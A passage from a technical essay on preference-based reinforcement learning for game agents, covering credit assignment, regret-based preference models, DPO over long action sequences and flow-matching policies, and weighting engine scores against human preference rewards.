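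Weighting every step equally is crude, because one fall may decide a judge's opinion of a whole clip. Kim and colleagues therefore gave each step a weight $w_t$ and replaced each sum with $\sum_t w_t \hat r_t$. Their transformer computes the weights, which add up to one, by attention over the entire clip. In recordings of a robot in a maze, the weight rose sharply when the robot turned towards the goal or flipped over. On four walking tasks, robots trained with this reward model averaged 84, compared with 62 for plain summed rewards and 84 for the task's true reward.

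A later comparison makes the advantage look much smaller. Gao, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Hindsight Preference Learning for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, reran both methods on the same four tasks with the same human labels. Their results average 81 for the transformer and 78 for summed rewards. They found that implementation details, such as how the rewards are rescaled, can change the scores considerably. The attention weights affect only how the reward model learns. Kim and colleagues train the robot on the unweighted reward $\hat r_t$ at each step, so the robot gets no direct signal about which of its actions were critical.

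Summed rewards can also teach an agent to gamble. In an example from Gao and colleagues, a risky action leads to a good state 10% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time, while a safe action always leads to a neutral state. The preference data contain four comparisons, in which three of the five gambles happen to succeed. In almost half of 500 training runs, a model with summed rewards scored the gamble above the safe action. The model predicted every label correctly in all 500 runs, so checking its accuracy would not have revealed the fault.

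Their remedy, Hindsight Preference Learning, scores a step by its likely futures. First, a network learns from unlabelled recordings to compress the next few steps into a vector $z$, and to predict which vectors are likely after a given state and action. Next, a reward model learns $\hat r(s_t,a_t,z_t)$ from the preferences, with the future that actually followed. Finally, the reward for a step is the average over the futures that could have followed:

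$$\hat r(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim f(\cdot \mid s_t,a_t)}\big[\hat r(s_t,a_t,z)\big],$$

where $f$ is the learned distribution of futures. If a successful gamble is worth 1 and a failed one −1, the gamble earns $0.1 - 0.9 = -0.8$, which is below the 0 for playing safe. The unlabelled recordings supply the 10%, so the few labelled clips no longer have to contain the right proportion of lucky escapes.

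On a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, Hindsight Preference Learning scored 70.9, although its results varied widely between training runs. Summed rewards scored 14.1, the transformer 11.2, and the true reward 78.5. Imitating the preferred clips without any reward scored 36.4, better than both summed rewards and the transformer. Hindsight Preference Learning was not the best method on every task, and its results became erratic and sometimes fell when it looked too far ahead. It also received the robot's positions and movements directly, and compressing a future made of screen images would probably be harder. In a game, the likely futures would come from recorded players, so a trick jump that most of them missed might earn a low reward even after the agent had learned to land it.

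### Discounting and value functions

Discounting does not help much when the only reward comes at the end. As *SLEA-RL* (2026) sets out for language agents, the return that an action at step $t$ receives is then

$$\hat R_t = \gamma^{T-t} R(\tau).$$

Discounting the final score gives actions credit by how close they were to the end, regardless of what they did. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.999, an action 2,200 steps before the end gets about 11% of the final score. With 0.99, it gets less than a billionth. A heavy discount reduces noise by ignoring the distant results of an action, which in the companion's match would include the effect of wasting the healing item.

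A value function can give credit sooner. Let $V(h_t)$ be the expected future reward after history $h_t$. The surprise at each step, and the advantage that PPO assigns to the action, are

$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(h_{t+1}) - V(h_t), \qquad \hat A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}.$$

If wasting the item lowers the chance of winning from 60% to 45%, an accurate value function $V$ gives that action a penalty of about 0.15 immediately (with $\gamma$ close to 1). The setting $\lambda$ controls how much the advantage relies on $V$. At $\lambda=0$ it depends on the value estimate for the next state, and at $\lambda=1$ it depends on the rewards that actually followed. Lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but makes the credit given to each action more sensitive to errors in $V$.

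Ahmadian and colleagues got their best PPO results on chat at $\lambda=1$, and results worsened steadily as $\lambda$ fell. They expect the opposite trade-off in a highly random environment, where reducing noise is worth some error. Their finding about REINFORCE is therefore a poor guide to long matches. It carried over to the jump pads because the runs were short and the fine-tuned agent already succeeded often. A value function for a game would be harder to train than one for chat, since it must estimate the future from partial information. If the last few seconds of frames do not show whether the companion still has its item, the estimate cannot change when the item is gone.

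### Judging outcomes or decisions

These methods also depend on what people mean when they prefer a clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, dispute the assumption that people add up the rewards they see, a sum called the partial return. They propose that people instead judge how far each action falls short of the best available one. This shortfall is the clip's regret:

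$$\mathrm{regret}(\tau) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\big].$$

Here $V^*(s_t)$ is the expected future reward under the best possible play from state $s_t$, and $Q^*(s_t,a_t)$ is the same quantity if the agent first takes action $a_t$. A clip of perfect play has zero regret.

Suppose an agent loses one point for every step it takes until it reaches a goal, and two clips each show it taking two steps from a position five steps from the goal. In the first clip it walks toward the goal, and in the second it walks away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so the standard model predicts that judges will split evenly. The first clip has zero regret. The second leaves the agent seven steps from the goal, for a likely total of −9 instead of −5, so its regret is 4. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of judges will choose the first clip.

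The two models can also predict opposite choices. In another of Knox's examples, one clip shows a car speeding towards a wall that it has not yet hit, and the other shows a car avoiding a serious crash but getting scraped. The first has the higher partial return because the scrape loses points, but most people would probably prefer the second.

Knox and colleagues collected human preferences on a simple delivery game and found that regret predicted them better than the reward in the clip did, and led to better policies. Kim's experiments also suggest that people look beyond the reward in the clip. Human labels often disagreed with labels computed from summed task rewards, in one case because people considered which way the robot was heading. A weakness of the regret model is that it assumes judges can recognise good play. Someone new to a game may not notice that the companion should have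 saved its healing item.

The choice of preference model affects what an agent learns even with unlimited data. Adding a constant to the reward for every step does not change which of two equally long clips has the higher total, so the preferences cannot determine that constant. If the learned reward is +1 per step when the true reward is −1, an agent that should hurry to the goal learns to avoid it. In a match that ends when one side wins, a companion might learn to delay victory. Researchers often avoid this problem by making every run the same length. Knox and colleagues prove that the regret model does not have it.

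Chance makes the difference between outcomes and decisions more obvious. Suppose a gamble has an even chance of losing 10 points or winning a fixed prize, and the alternative is a safe 0. If the prize is either 9 or 11, the gamble is worth taking only when it is 11. Judges who always choose the better outcome rank the win first, the safe result second and the loss last in both cases, so nobody can tell from their labels whether to gamble. Judges who compare decisions would favour the gamble when the prize is 11, even in a clip where it failed.

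The dispute between the regret model and the partial-return model largely doesn't affect chat replies. Two complete replies start from the same prompt, each ends the episode, and nothing random happens after the language model has chosen its tokens. Knox and colleagues show that the regret and partial-return models make identical predictions under these conditions. Two clips from the middle of different matches meet none of these conditions.

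Developers can also influence which standard judges apply. Christiano's contractors were told to judge outcomes by choosing the clip in which better things happened. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues found in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) that training people in a standard brought their choices close to it. On a new task, the effect disappeared for one of the standards, perhaps because people were tired. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker and less reliable effects.

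If judges do compare decisions, a reward model that adds up scores for each step learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, $Q^*-V^*$, instead of a reward. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines what happens when this advantage is treated as a reward. In the regret model, preferences depend on the sum of $Q^*-V^*$ over the steps, so each step's learned score approximates how much worse the action was than the best one. Wasting the healing item then gets a low score at once, because the judge has already considered its later effects. This could make credit assignment much easier in a long game if the judges play well enough.

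### Language agents and robots with the same problem

The problem now arises in training language models too. Zhang's survey includes 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main purpose is to assign credit. Of these, 31 concern agents that act over many turns or a mixture of tasks. When such an agent makes a bad tool call on its third turn and then fails, a single score penalises dozens of sensible later turns as much as the bad call.

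One approach is to give each turn its own credit. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025) describes a method called MT-GRPO, which combines immediate feedback on a turn, such as the quality of a search, with a share of the final result. *VETTA* (October 2026) trains one value network to estimate how useful each turn was and how useful each token was within it, then updates the model with PPO. Value functions are thus being used again for long tasks, although Ahmadian and colleagues found them unnecessary for short replies.

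Another approach is to group small choices into larger ones. Vision-language-action models (VLAs) extend a VLM to output control actions, usually for a robot, and often produce several actions as a chunk. In *BEE* (2026), a value network scores a chunk of $K$ actions by its discounted rewards plus the estimated value of what follows. With ten actions in a chunk at ten actions a second, a five-minute game has 300 decisions to credit instead of 3,000. In *CO-RFT* (2025), the network also predicts the return after each action in the chunk, which retains some information about where the chunk went wrong. Training such networks on images and language remains difficult, according to *VGAS* (2026).

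Researchers have already applied this idea from robotics to language agents. *Act More, Decide Less* (2026) trains an agent to choose how many actions to take before it thinks again, because the right number depends on the situation. That would also suit games, where an agent could commit to long chunks of actions while running across a map and short ones in a fight.

Some methods for language models are easier to use with text than with games. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) divides an answer into reasoning steps, returns to a chosen step and has the model continue again from there. Comparing the new endings shows whether the step helped. *Proximity-Based Multi-Turn Optimization* (2026) compares similar situations, so it does not need identical ones. In a game, it would need a measure of similarity that distinguishes an empty doorway from one with an enemy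 behind it.

Zhang proves that returning to the same state gives an unbiased estimate of how much an action mattered, if everything else about the continuation follows the same rules. Ordinary logs may not be enough to make this estimate. Suppose an agent hears an enemy behind a door on half of its visits. It always retreats when it hears one, always advances when it doesn't, and survives every time. You can't tell from a log without sound whether retreating is better than advancing, because the agent never tried both actions in the same hidden situation.

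A studio can test the effect of a single decision, such as the companion's use of its healing item, if the game engine can save and restore the full state. The studio would load the moment before the companion used the item, have the companion use it in ten continuations and keep it in ten others, and compare the scores. If four minutes remained in the match and the game ran only at normal speed, the test would take 80 minutes on one machine.

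## Direct preference optimisation with keys, mice and continuous controls

REINFORCE and PPO need new gameplay, which is slow to collect when a game runs only at normal speed. DPO can train the policy on recorded comparisons alone. It relies on premise 6, that developers can compute and directly change the probability of an output.

The game's rules and chance events affect the tuned policy and the reference equally, so they cancel from the ratio of a run's two probabilities and leave one log-ratio per step:

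$$\Delta_t(\tau) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The DPO loss for a preferred run $\tau_w$ and a rejected run $\tau_l$ is then

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_t \Delta_t(\tau_w) - \sum_t \Delta_t(\tau_l)\Big]\Big).$$

An agent with separate key and stick settings, such as the one for *Bleeding Edge*, can compute this as easily as a language model. Preference Goal Tuning used a DPO loss over whole trajectories in Minecraft. It is less clear what the sum measures when a run contains thousands of actions.

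### Thousands of tiny changes

Suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and $\Delta_t$ is 0.01 higher in the preferred run than in the rejected one at every step. Training could achieve this by making each preferred action about 0.5% more likely and each rejected action about 0.5% less likely. A preferred action with a probability of 50% would move to about 50.25%.

| Length of each output | Total margin | Sigmoid of $\beta$ × margin | Loss |
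|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| 500 tokens | 5 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 steps | 30 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The DPO loss starts at 0.69. For a pair of five-minute runs at ten actions a second, changes too small to notice in any one action add up over each run and bring the loss almost to zero. Update strength is proportional to one minus the sigmoid in the loss, so by then it has dropped to about a tenth of its initial value.

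The same total of 30 could come from ten decisive steps with a margin of 3 each and no change anywhere else. That would alter the agent's play a great deal, since a margin of 3 corresponds to a twentyfold change in relative probability. The DPO loss is the same for both solutions. Dividing the sum by the number of steps, or lowering $\beta$ for longer runs, would keep the update strong for longer, but neither would identify the ten steps that mattered.

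Frequent actions make this worse. Suppose an agent does nothing on 80% of steps, and the preferred run has 2,450 idle steps out of 3,000 while the rejected run has 2,350. Raising the idle rate to about 84%, regardless of what is on the screen, produces the full margin of 30. If the judge preferred the first run because the agent waited in ambush at the right moment, the agent has learned to wait more everywhere. Over many pairs, differences in idling that are unrelated to the preference should cancel out, but a small dataset may have too few pairs.

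### A comparison for every step

Developers can avoid long sums by comparing two actions in the same situation. In *FlowPRO*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this by fine-tuning two vision-language-action models (VLAs) on a real two-armed robot, which had to pack cosmetics, cap a pen, insert a USB plug and fill a pencil case. After three rounds of training, this method succeeded in 92% to 99% of attempts, depending on the task and model, compared with 87% to 95% for a method that compares whole trajectories.

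Wu and colleagues attribute the gap to the trajectory's length, which dilutes what the policy can learn about each state. They add that whole trajectories take so much memory that training has to skip some states. The two methods used different losses, so length may not explain the whole gap. Comparing whole trajectories still beat the standard method of imitating human corrections on every task with both models.

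Two actions for the same situation are hard to find because two runs soon diverge. In *FlowPRO*, an operator who saw the robot about to fail moved it back to an earlier position, restored the scene and demonstrated the right behaviour. This gave a good and a bad continuation from the same start. For later states in the bad continuation, a program drew a smooth path from the robot's position to the nearest part of the good continuation and used that path as the preferred action. A game studio could collect such pairs more easily by loading a saved state and handing the controls to a person. Drawing the connecting path would be harder, because a straight line to the good route may pass through a wall or an enemy.

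Verma, Kulur and colleagues (2026), in *PREFINE*, take the missing action from the policy itself. Their aim is to make a competent policy safer using recordings of safe and unsafe runs. For a state $s$ and action $a^+$ from a safe run, the program samples another action $a^-$ from the current policy and treats it as the worse one. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^+\mid s)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a^-\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a^-\mid s)}\Big]\Big) - \lambda\log\pi_\theta(a^+\mid s),$$

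where the last term imitates the safe action and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For an action from an unsafe run, the sampled action counts as the better one and the imitation term is absent.

Verma and colleagues report that this cut safety violations and catastrophic failures by 60% to 92% on simulated control tasks while the policies kept their performance. But the labels were very noisy. By the paper's measure, contradictory labels fell from about 70% of comparisons to 62% over training on one running task, and from 54% to 38% on a walking task. Taking the other action from the most similar recorded state, where one was available, produced even more contradictions. Performance collapsed when the imitation term was removed, so imitating safe runs may account for much of the success.

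A game agent would probably get noisy labels too. Even if one carelessly thrown grenade ruined a match, PREFINE would treat every action in that match as worse than what the policy would do instead.

### Keys, sticks and mouse movements

The probabilities in the DPO loss also depend on how the developers encode an action. The *Bleeding Edge* agent chooses each of its sixteen settings independently, given what it has observed. Suppose such an agent can pass a pillar on either side and should turn the camera towards the side it takes. Judges prefer "move left, look left" to "move left, look right", and training on that comparison makes looking left more likely. They also prefer "move right, look right" to "move right, look left", which makes looking right more likely. With equal numbers of both comparisons, the updates cancel, and no choice of independent probabilities can bring the average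 loss below its starting value of 0.69.

A language model avoids this problem because it chooses each token after the previous ones. A game agent that acts frame by frame can partly avoid it, since a tenth of a second later it can observe which way it is moving and turn the camera to match. It can't do this if it carries out a whole chunk of actions before it observes again.

Yi, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Discrete Actions Make Good Continuous Controllers?*, call such mismatches factorisation error. They trained robot policies to output chunks of actions, with each coordinate divided into 512 bins. On RoboCasa, a set of simulated household tasks, three ways of choosing the bins gave these success rates:

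| How the policy chooses the bins | Without guidance | With guidance | Probability of a chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at once, independently | 27.1% | 49.2% | a simple product |
| One time step after another | 42.8% | 48.3% | a product, each step given the earlier ones |
| All together, revised repeatedly | 52.3% | 53.9% | no simple formula |

Guidance amplifies the difference between the policy's predictions with and without the observation, much as SIMA amplifies the effect of its instruction. This concentrates probability on fewer options, so the independent choices clash less often. Guidance also makes the agent act on different probabilities from those used in an ordinary DPO loss.

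The results show a trade-off for preference tuning. The policy with the simplest probabilities did worst without guidance, and the best-performing policy has no simple probability. Choosing actions one time step at a time keeps the probability exact and moderately lowers success, but a 24-step chunk then takes 24 predictions in sequence, which may be too slow for a fast game.

Bins also limit how finely an agent can aim. If a mouse can turn the camera by up to 22 degrees either way in one step, eleven equal bins are each 4 degrees wide, and the chosen turn can be off by up to 2 degrees. With 512 bins, the error is below 0.05 degrees. Bins can also be made narrow where movements are common and wide where they are rare. In Yi and colleagues' tests, such bins raised the success rate of independent choices without guidance from 27.1% to 49.8%.

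The loss treats bins as unrelated labels, so turning one bin too far counts as a different action, just as turning the wrong way does. The network may still learn something about which bins are close together. Yi and colleagues compared the output weights for different bins and found that 88% of bins in the independent policy had weights most similar to those of a direct neighbour. Making one turn more likely will therefore probably make slightly larger and smaller turns more likely too.

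Keys lack even this kind of order, and many sequences of key presses produce the same motion. Suppose an agent can reach a jump pad with ten key patterns, each with a probability of 3%, and a judge that sees only where the character goes prefers a run that used one of them. DPO adjusts the likelihood of the key presses, so it might double that pattern's probability to 6%. If the extra 3 percentage points came entirely from the other nine patterns, the agent would reach the pad only as often as before.

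Text has a milder form of this problem. Many wordings express the same answer, but readers judge the wording too, whereas a viewer usually can't tell whether a player tapped a key or held it down. A network may generalise from one key pattern to similar ones, as it can with paraphrases, so the worst case above is unlikely. Developers can test for it by measuring how often the tuned agent reaches the pad, rather than the probability it assigns to the preferred recording.

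A policy can also learn from preferences without any likelihood. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, measure how far the policy's actions lie from the recorded ones. For a recording $\tau$ of $T$ steps, the distance is

$$d(\pi,\tau) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{\tilde a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s_t)}\big[\,\|\tilde a - a_t\|\,\big].$$

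Training brings the policy's actions closer to those in preferred recordings than to those in rejected ones, with an extra penalty for moving away from both. The distance is averaged over each recording, so longer recordings don't inflate it. With 100 to 500 human comparisons per task, the method matched or outperformed earlier preference methods on simulated robots. Distance is a meaningful measure for a joystick or mouse, where a small difference usually means a similar movement. It means little for keys, since "jump" is no closer to "crouch" than to "reload".

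### A certain point or a gamble

DPO can also learn the wrong lesson when the game itself involves chance. Suppose action A always pays 1 point, and action B pays 100 points with a probability of 0.2 and nothing otherwise. B is worth 20 points on average. A judge compares the outcomes of one run with A and one with B, and chooses between them according to the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that A wins is

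$$0.8\,\sigma(1-0) + 0.2\,\sigma(1-100) \approx 0.8 \times 0.73 + 0 \approx 0.58.$$

A wins most comparisons because B usually scores nothing, and even a huge win counts as at most one preference. If the policy starts with equal probabilities and $\beta$ is 0.1, DPO fits A's 58% win rate by making A about 31 times as likely as B. The tuned agent then chooses A 97% of the time and scores about 1.6 points on average, compared with 10.5 before tuning. Comparing a lucky run of B with an unlucky one doesn't help, because the action is the same in both and its log-ratio cancels.

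The derivation of DPO does not hold for game agents because its ideal solution makes high-scoring runs more probable, which requires control over the whole run. A language model has that control because it chooses every token. A game agent can choose an action more often, but it cannot control whether that action leads to a high score.

A reward model that scores the outcome can avoid the error if the agent then practises online. The agent tries B repeatedly, receives the high score about one time in five, and reinforcement learning averages the results. The scores don't have to be exact, but B will only have the higher average if the model scores the big prize more than 5 points above nothing. Comparisons give the model limited help in learning the size of that gap, because judges will prefer the prize to any other outcome almost every time, whether the gap is 10 points or 100. Judges could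 instead rate how much better one outcome is than another.

Ordinary text generation doesn't involve this kind of randomness from the environment, but language agents that search the web or run programs can face the same problem as game agents.

Contrastive Preference Learning, published by Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues in 2024, interprets the labels differently. Wu and colleagues describe it as a reformulation based on regret that needs no reward model. In the regret model, a judge compares how good the decisions were, which depends on the advantage $Q^*-V^*$ of each action. When the objective includes a KL penalty, as in DPO, the best policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

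$$Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)},$$

with the future cost of the penalty included in $Q^*$ and $V^*$. Replacing the advantages in the regret model with these log-ratios, without discounting, gives exactly the trajectory DPO loss at the start of this section.

Chance causes no problem this time, because $Q^*$ already averages over everything that might happen in the game after the action. DPO therefore favours B if judges compare decisions instead of outcomes. But the judges need to know something about the odds, which is hard to learn from a few recordings. A judge who watches ten gambles has an 11% chance of seeing no wins.

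### Policies that turn noise into actions

Many recent robot policies don't choose from a list of options at all. A flow-matching policy starts with random numbers $\varepsilon$, one for each number in the action chunk, and gradually transforms them into an action. At each small step, the network $v_\theta$ gives the direction in which the numbers should move. During training it receives a mixture of noise and a recorded action $a$,

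$$x_u = (1-u)\,\varepsilon + u\,a,$$

and learns to predict the direction $a-\varepsilon$. The number $u$ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished action. Diffusion policies also generate actions by removing noise in steps.

Such a policy can easily produce an action but cannot easily give its probability. Kwon, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *JKO-GRPO*, explain that this requires integrating the divergence of $v_\theta$, which measures how much the flow spreads out or squeezes together nearby points. If $\mu$ is the density of the starting noise, then

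$$\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s) = \log\mu(x_0) - \int_0^1 \nabla\cdot v_\theta(x_u,u,s)\,du.$$

An exact calculation needs a separate derivative for each number in the chunk at every step of the integration. Wu and colleagues give the example of a chunk of 1,000 numbers for two robot arms. A language model, by contrast, produces the probability of every token in a reply in a single pass.

Wu and colleagues therefore use the training error in place of the missing probability. If the network predicts the direction towards an action accurately, they treat that action as likely. Their substitute for the log-ratio, already multiplied by $\beta$, is

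$$r_\theta(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,a) - \ell_\theta(s,a)\big), \qquad \ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{u,\varepsilon}\big[\|v_\theta(x_u,u,s) - (a-\varepsilon)\|^2\big].$$

Using this directly in DPO went badly. The loss depends only on the gap $r_\theta(s,a_w)-r_\theta(s,a_l)$, so training can make both actions less likely as long as the rejected one falls further. In *FlowPRO*, the value for preferred actions dropped to around −100, and the robot moved in ways that resembled neither recording. The remedy adds a penalty for each of the two actions,

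$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(r_\theta(s,a)) + \log\sigma(-r_\theta(s,a))\big],$$

which is lowest when $r_\theta$ is zero and keeps both values near the reference. The full method also imitates the preferred actions. Wu and colleagues tested each part on the cosmetics task after one round of training:

| Training | Success with familiar object positions | Success with new positions |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 13% | 5% |
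| DPO and imitation | 87% | 70% |
| Imitation alone | 90% | 75% |
| DPO and the penalty | 88% | 81% |
| DPO, the penalty and imitation | 94% | 91% |

Adding DPO to imitation without the penalty made the robot slightly worse than imitation alone. With the penalty, the rejected actions became useful, especially when objects were in new positions. In a policy with discrete controls, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected actions can also both fall, but the lost probability goes to other valid settings, so the result may be less extreme.

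Liu (2026), in *CrossVLA*, used nearly the same substitute in simulation and reports a better result for DPO than the evidence supports. After tuning, a flow-matching model called π0.5 averaged a 98.0% success rate on four sets of tasks, 1.15 percentage points above the published figure for the untuned model. But when Liu reran the untuned model, it scored 100%, 98%, 100% and 94% on the four sets, the same as after tuning. The experiment therefore shows no gain, although scores this high left little room for one. It also shows that DPO with this substitute doesn't always ruin a policy, but Liu trained for at most 500 steps with one pair at a time, which may have been too little to cause a collapse.

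In the same study, Liu used DPO to tune OpenVLA, a model that outputs actions as tokens with exact probabilities. Its average success rate rose to 73%, from about 63% in Liu's own test of the untuned model. This is better evidence for DPO, but the tuned model scored below the roughly 77% average published for the untuned one. Liu attributes this to different sampling settings.

### When the training error can stand in for probability

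Han, Sun and Lin (2026) show in *When Can Conditional Flow Matching Replace Pointwise Negative Log-Likelihood?* that the negative log-probability of an output equals a known constant, plus the weighted training error, plus two remainders that the substitute leaves out. One remainder depends on how the network's errors in direction relate to errors in the slope of its log-density. The other comes from stopping the calculation just before the noise reaches zero, and vanishes as the stopping point approaches zero.

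The usual training error, which weights every noise level equally, is generally the wrong measure of a single output's log-probability, even after perfect training. In that case, weighting the error by $u/(1-u)$ removes the main part of the discrepancy. This weighting gives much more weight to the last stages, where little noise remains. On synthetic data with 32 dimensions, it reduced the average error in the log-probability from 19.4 to 3.0.

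DPO compares a policy that is still changing with its reference, and neither weighting gives a guarantee for that comparison. Han and colleagues give an example with a round cloud of points in two dimensions. They add a rotation to the flow, so points circle the centre as noise turns into outputs. Rotation leaves a round cloud unchanged, so no output becomes more or less likely. But the training error at the centre rises, and with a rotation of strength 3 the substitute implies that the central output has become about 20 times less likely. DPO subtracts the value for one action from the value for another, so such an error cancels only if it affects both actions equally.

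A poor estimate of probability can still help an agent improve. In the same study, models trained online with the substitute reached average rewards of 0.91 to 0.995, even though their log-ratios were off by an average of 1.6 in one case and about 1,383 in another. Training was more stable when the researchers updated the reference often enough and limited the size of each change. The tests used synthetic data and small images rather than action policies, but their results fit those of *FlowPRO*, where the method worked once a penalty kept the policy near its reference.

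Developers who can run online practice can also add a little fresh noise at each step of the flow, which gives each step a simple probability, and then use ordinary reinforcement learning on those steps. Kwon and colleagues combine this with distances between actions. The agent tries several chunks from the same restored state, and training moves each chunk towards others that scored better, with a penalty for moving far. This improved success in all 13 unfamiliar scenes of one robot simulator. The method needs no probability for the finished action, but it requires a simulator that can return to an earlier state.

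Most of this evidence comes from robotics. Robot arms have continuous joints and usually do one task at a time, while a game agent combines keys with a mouse and may face opponents. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) brought flow matching to games in *GameWAM*. Their agent plays Minecraft and the shooter ViZDoom, and learns to predict both future images and its own controls. It was competitive with other agents and needed fewer actions in Minecraft. Guo and colleagues trained it on recorded and scripted play, without preferences, but its design shows what preference tuning would have to handle.

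GameWAM generates each key as a continuous number, which a program then converts to "pressed" or "not pressed". Two different numbers can produce the same key press, but the training error still counts them as different actions. The mouse turns the camera during play and moves a cursor in menus, so the agent predicts which mode it is in and uses a separate set of predictions for each. The agent carries out only the first part of each plan before looking at the screen and planning again, so a judge never sees the rest. A DPO loss on complete plans would also reward or penalise those unseen actions.

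Guo and colleagues also found that the starting noise can steer the camera. When they reused the same noise each time the agent planned, some noise samples made it keep turning in one direction, even spinning on the spot. A trajectory DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of successive chunks, which assumes the agent draws fresh noise for each one. Reusing noise breaks that assumption, and a judge who rejects a run because the agent kept spinning may be rejecting one unlucky noise sample. A developer can check for this by replaying the same situation with different noise before using the label.

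## Combining game scores with human preferences

An engine reward is a reward that a program computes from the game's internal state. The program can detect whether an agent keeps spinning on the spot by reading the camera's angle, and it can count kills, deaths and completed quests exactly and at almost no cost, so a studio doesn't need a judge for these checks. Engine rewards are the clearest advantage game developers have over chat developers, who seldom have a program that can distinguish a good reply from a bad one.

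Mathematics and code are the main language tasks that a program can score, by comparing an answer with the known one or running tests on the software. These checks normally score only the final result, and they can miss a wrong argument that reaches the right number or a bug that the tests don't cover. A game engine has the full state at every step, so it can also reward progress along the way. But a player wants more from a companion than a win, whereas the right answer is most of what someone wants from a calculation.

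### Exact scores in sixteen small games

Ouyang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Player-1*, trained agents on engine rewards in sixteen small 2D and 3D games. They built the games themselves, partly because writing reward programs for many commercial games is hard to scale. Each game has a running score $S$, and the reward at each step is the change in that score:

$$r_t = S(s_{t+1}) - S(s_t).$$

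The program reads the hidden state to compute the reward, while the agent receives only screenshots and text about the task and controls.

The smaller of their two models has 9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on recorded play, it succeeded in 10.5% of attempts at 300 Minecraft tasks. Reinforcement learning in the sixteen games raised this to 38.3%, although Minecraft was not one of them. Most of the gain came from combat tasks, where success rose from 12.5% to 52.3%. On gathering tasks, it rose from 6.6% to 10.4%. In the shooter ViZDoom, the model's average result improved, but its result on maps that test fighting on the move fell from 0.53 to 0.30. Training with exact rewards can therefore teach skills that carry over to other games, but the benefit is uneven.

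The gains from reinforcement learning also depended on imitation. On a set of Minecraft tasks used to monitor progress, 100 steps of reinforcement learning raised the fine-tuned model's success rate from 17.7% to 51.7%, but the original model's only from 12.7% to 16.7%.

Even an exact score depends on human choices. In one of the games, a spear duel, each hit earns a point and each unit of damage received subtracts half a point. Someone had to choose the size of that penalty, which affects how cautious the agent should be. Other qualities are missing from the score because no engine variable records them, such as whether a companion left the last enemy for a player who wanted the kill, or went easy on a novice without making it obvious. An engine can count kills at the place where opponents reappear, but it can't determine whether the other players think waiting there is fair.

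A game's score can leave out something people care about. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found that people who judged clips of *Montezuma's Revenge* penalised the character's death, while the game's score did not. Similarly, an agent trained with scripted rewards in the Playhouse environment was poorly prepared for people's instructions.

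### How many points good company is worth

The simplest way to use both signals is to add them. For a run $\tau$ with engine points $E(\tau)$ and a reward-model score $P(\tau)$, the total is

$$R(\tau) = E(\tau) + w\,P(\tau).$$

The weight $w$ sets how many engine points one unit of preference is worth. Suppose a companion earns one point per kill, and a reward model trained on players' judgements scores each match from 0 to 1. The reward model gives slightly higher scores to a companion that never fights, because such a companion never takes a kill from the player.

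| Companion's behaviour | Points | Preference score | Total, $w=10$ | Total, $w=50$ | Total, $w=200$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kills enemies where they reappear | 40 | 0.1 | 41 | 45 | 60 |
| Fights beside the player | 15 | 0.9 | 24 | 60 | 195 |
| Follows without fighting | 0 | 1.0 | 10 | 50 | 200 |

With a weight of 10, the preference score adds at most 10 points, while farming the reappearing enemies earns 25 points more than fighting beside the player. Reinforcement learning will therefore train the companion to farm, even if the reward model is perfectly accurate. With a weight of 200, the companion stops fighting. Any weight between about 31 and 150 produces the wanted behaviour.

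That range can change during training. If the agent gets better at farming and reaches 60 kills a match, farming totals 65 at a weight of 50 and overtakes fighting beside the player. A game update that doubles the points for a kill has the same effect. The preference scores can shift too, because comparisons don't fix their scale. Ibarz and colleagues rescaled their learned reward every 100,000 steps to keep training stable. In a weighted sum, each rescaling could also change how many points good company is worth.

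Capping the engine points is often safer than giving human preferences a larger weight. If kills stop counting after 15, an agent that farms kills and one that fights beside the player earn the same number of points once both reach the cap, and any positive weight on preferences favours the better companion. The cap has to suit the match, however, since a hard match may require more than 15 kills.

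### Limits, filters and shaping

A developer can instead maximize points while requiring a minimum average preference score, such as 0.7. The companion can meet this minimum by fighting beside the player in three matches out of four and farming in the fourth. Its average preference score is then 0.7, and it earns 21.25 points a match instead of 15. Requiring a minimum score in every match would rule this out, but someone would still have to choose the minimum. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) make this objection to constrained reinforcement learning in general, arguing that it moves the difficulty from designing a reward to specifying constraints.

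Another option is to use the game engine to select successful runs and ask people to compare only those. Judges then don't have to work out which side won, and they can't prefer a stylish loss to a dull win. But if the agent wins 10% of its matches, collecting 200 wins takes about 2,000 matches, or 167 hours of play at five minutes each. The reward model also isn't trained on losses and may score them arbitrarily, so the engine has to check for success during training too. A companion also gets no credit for behaving well in a match it loses.

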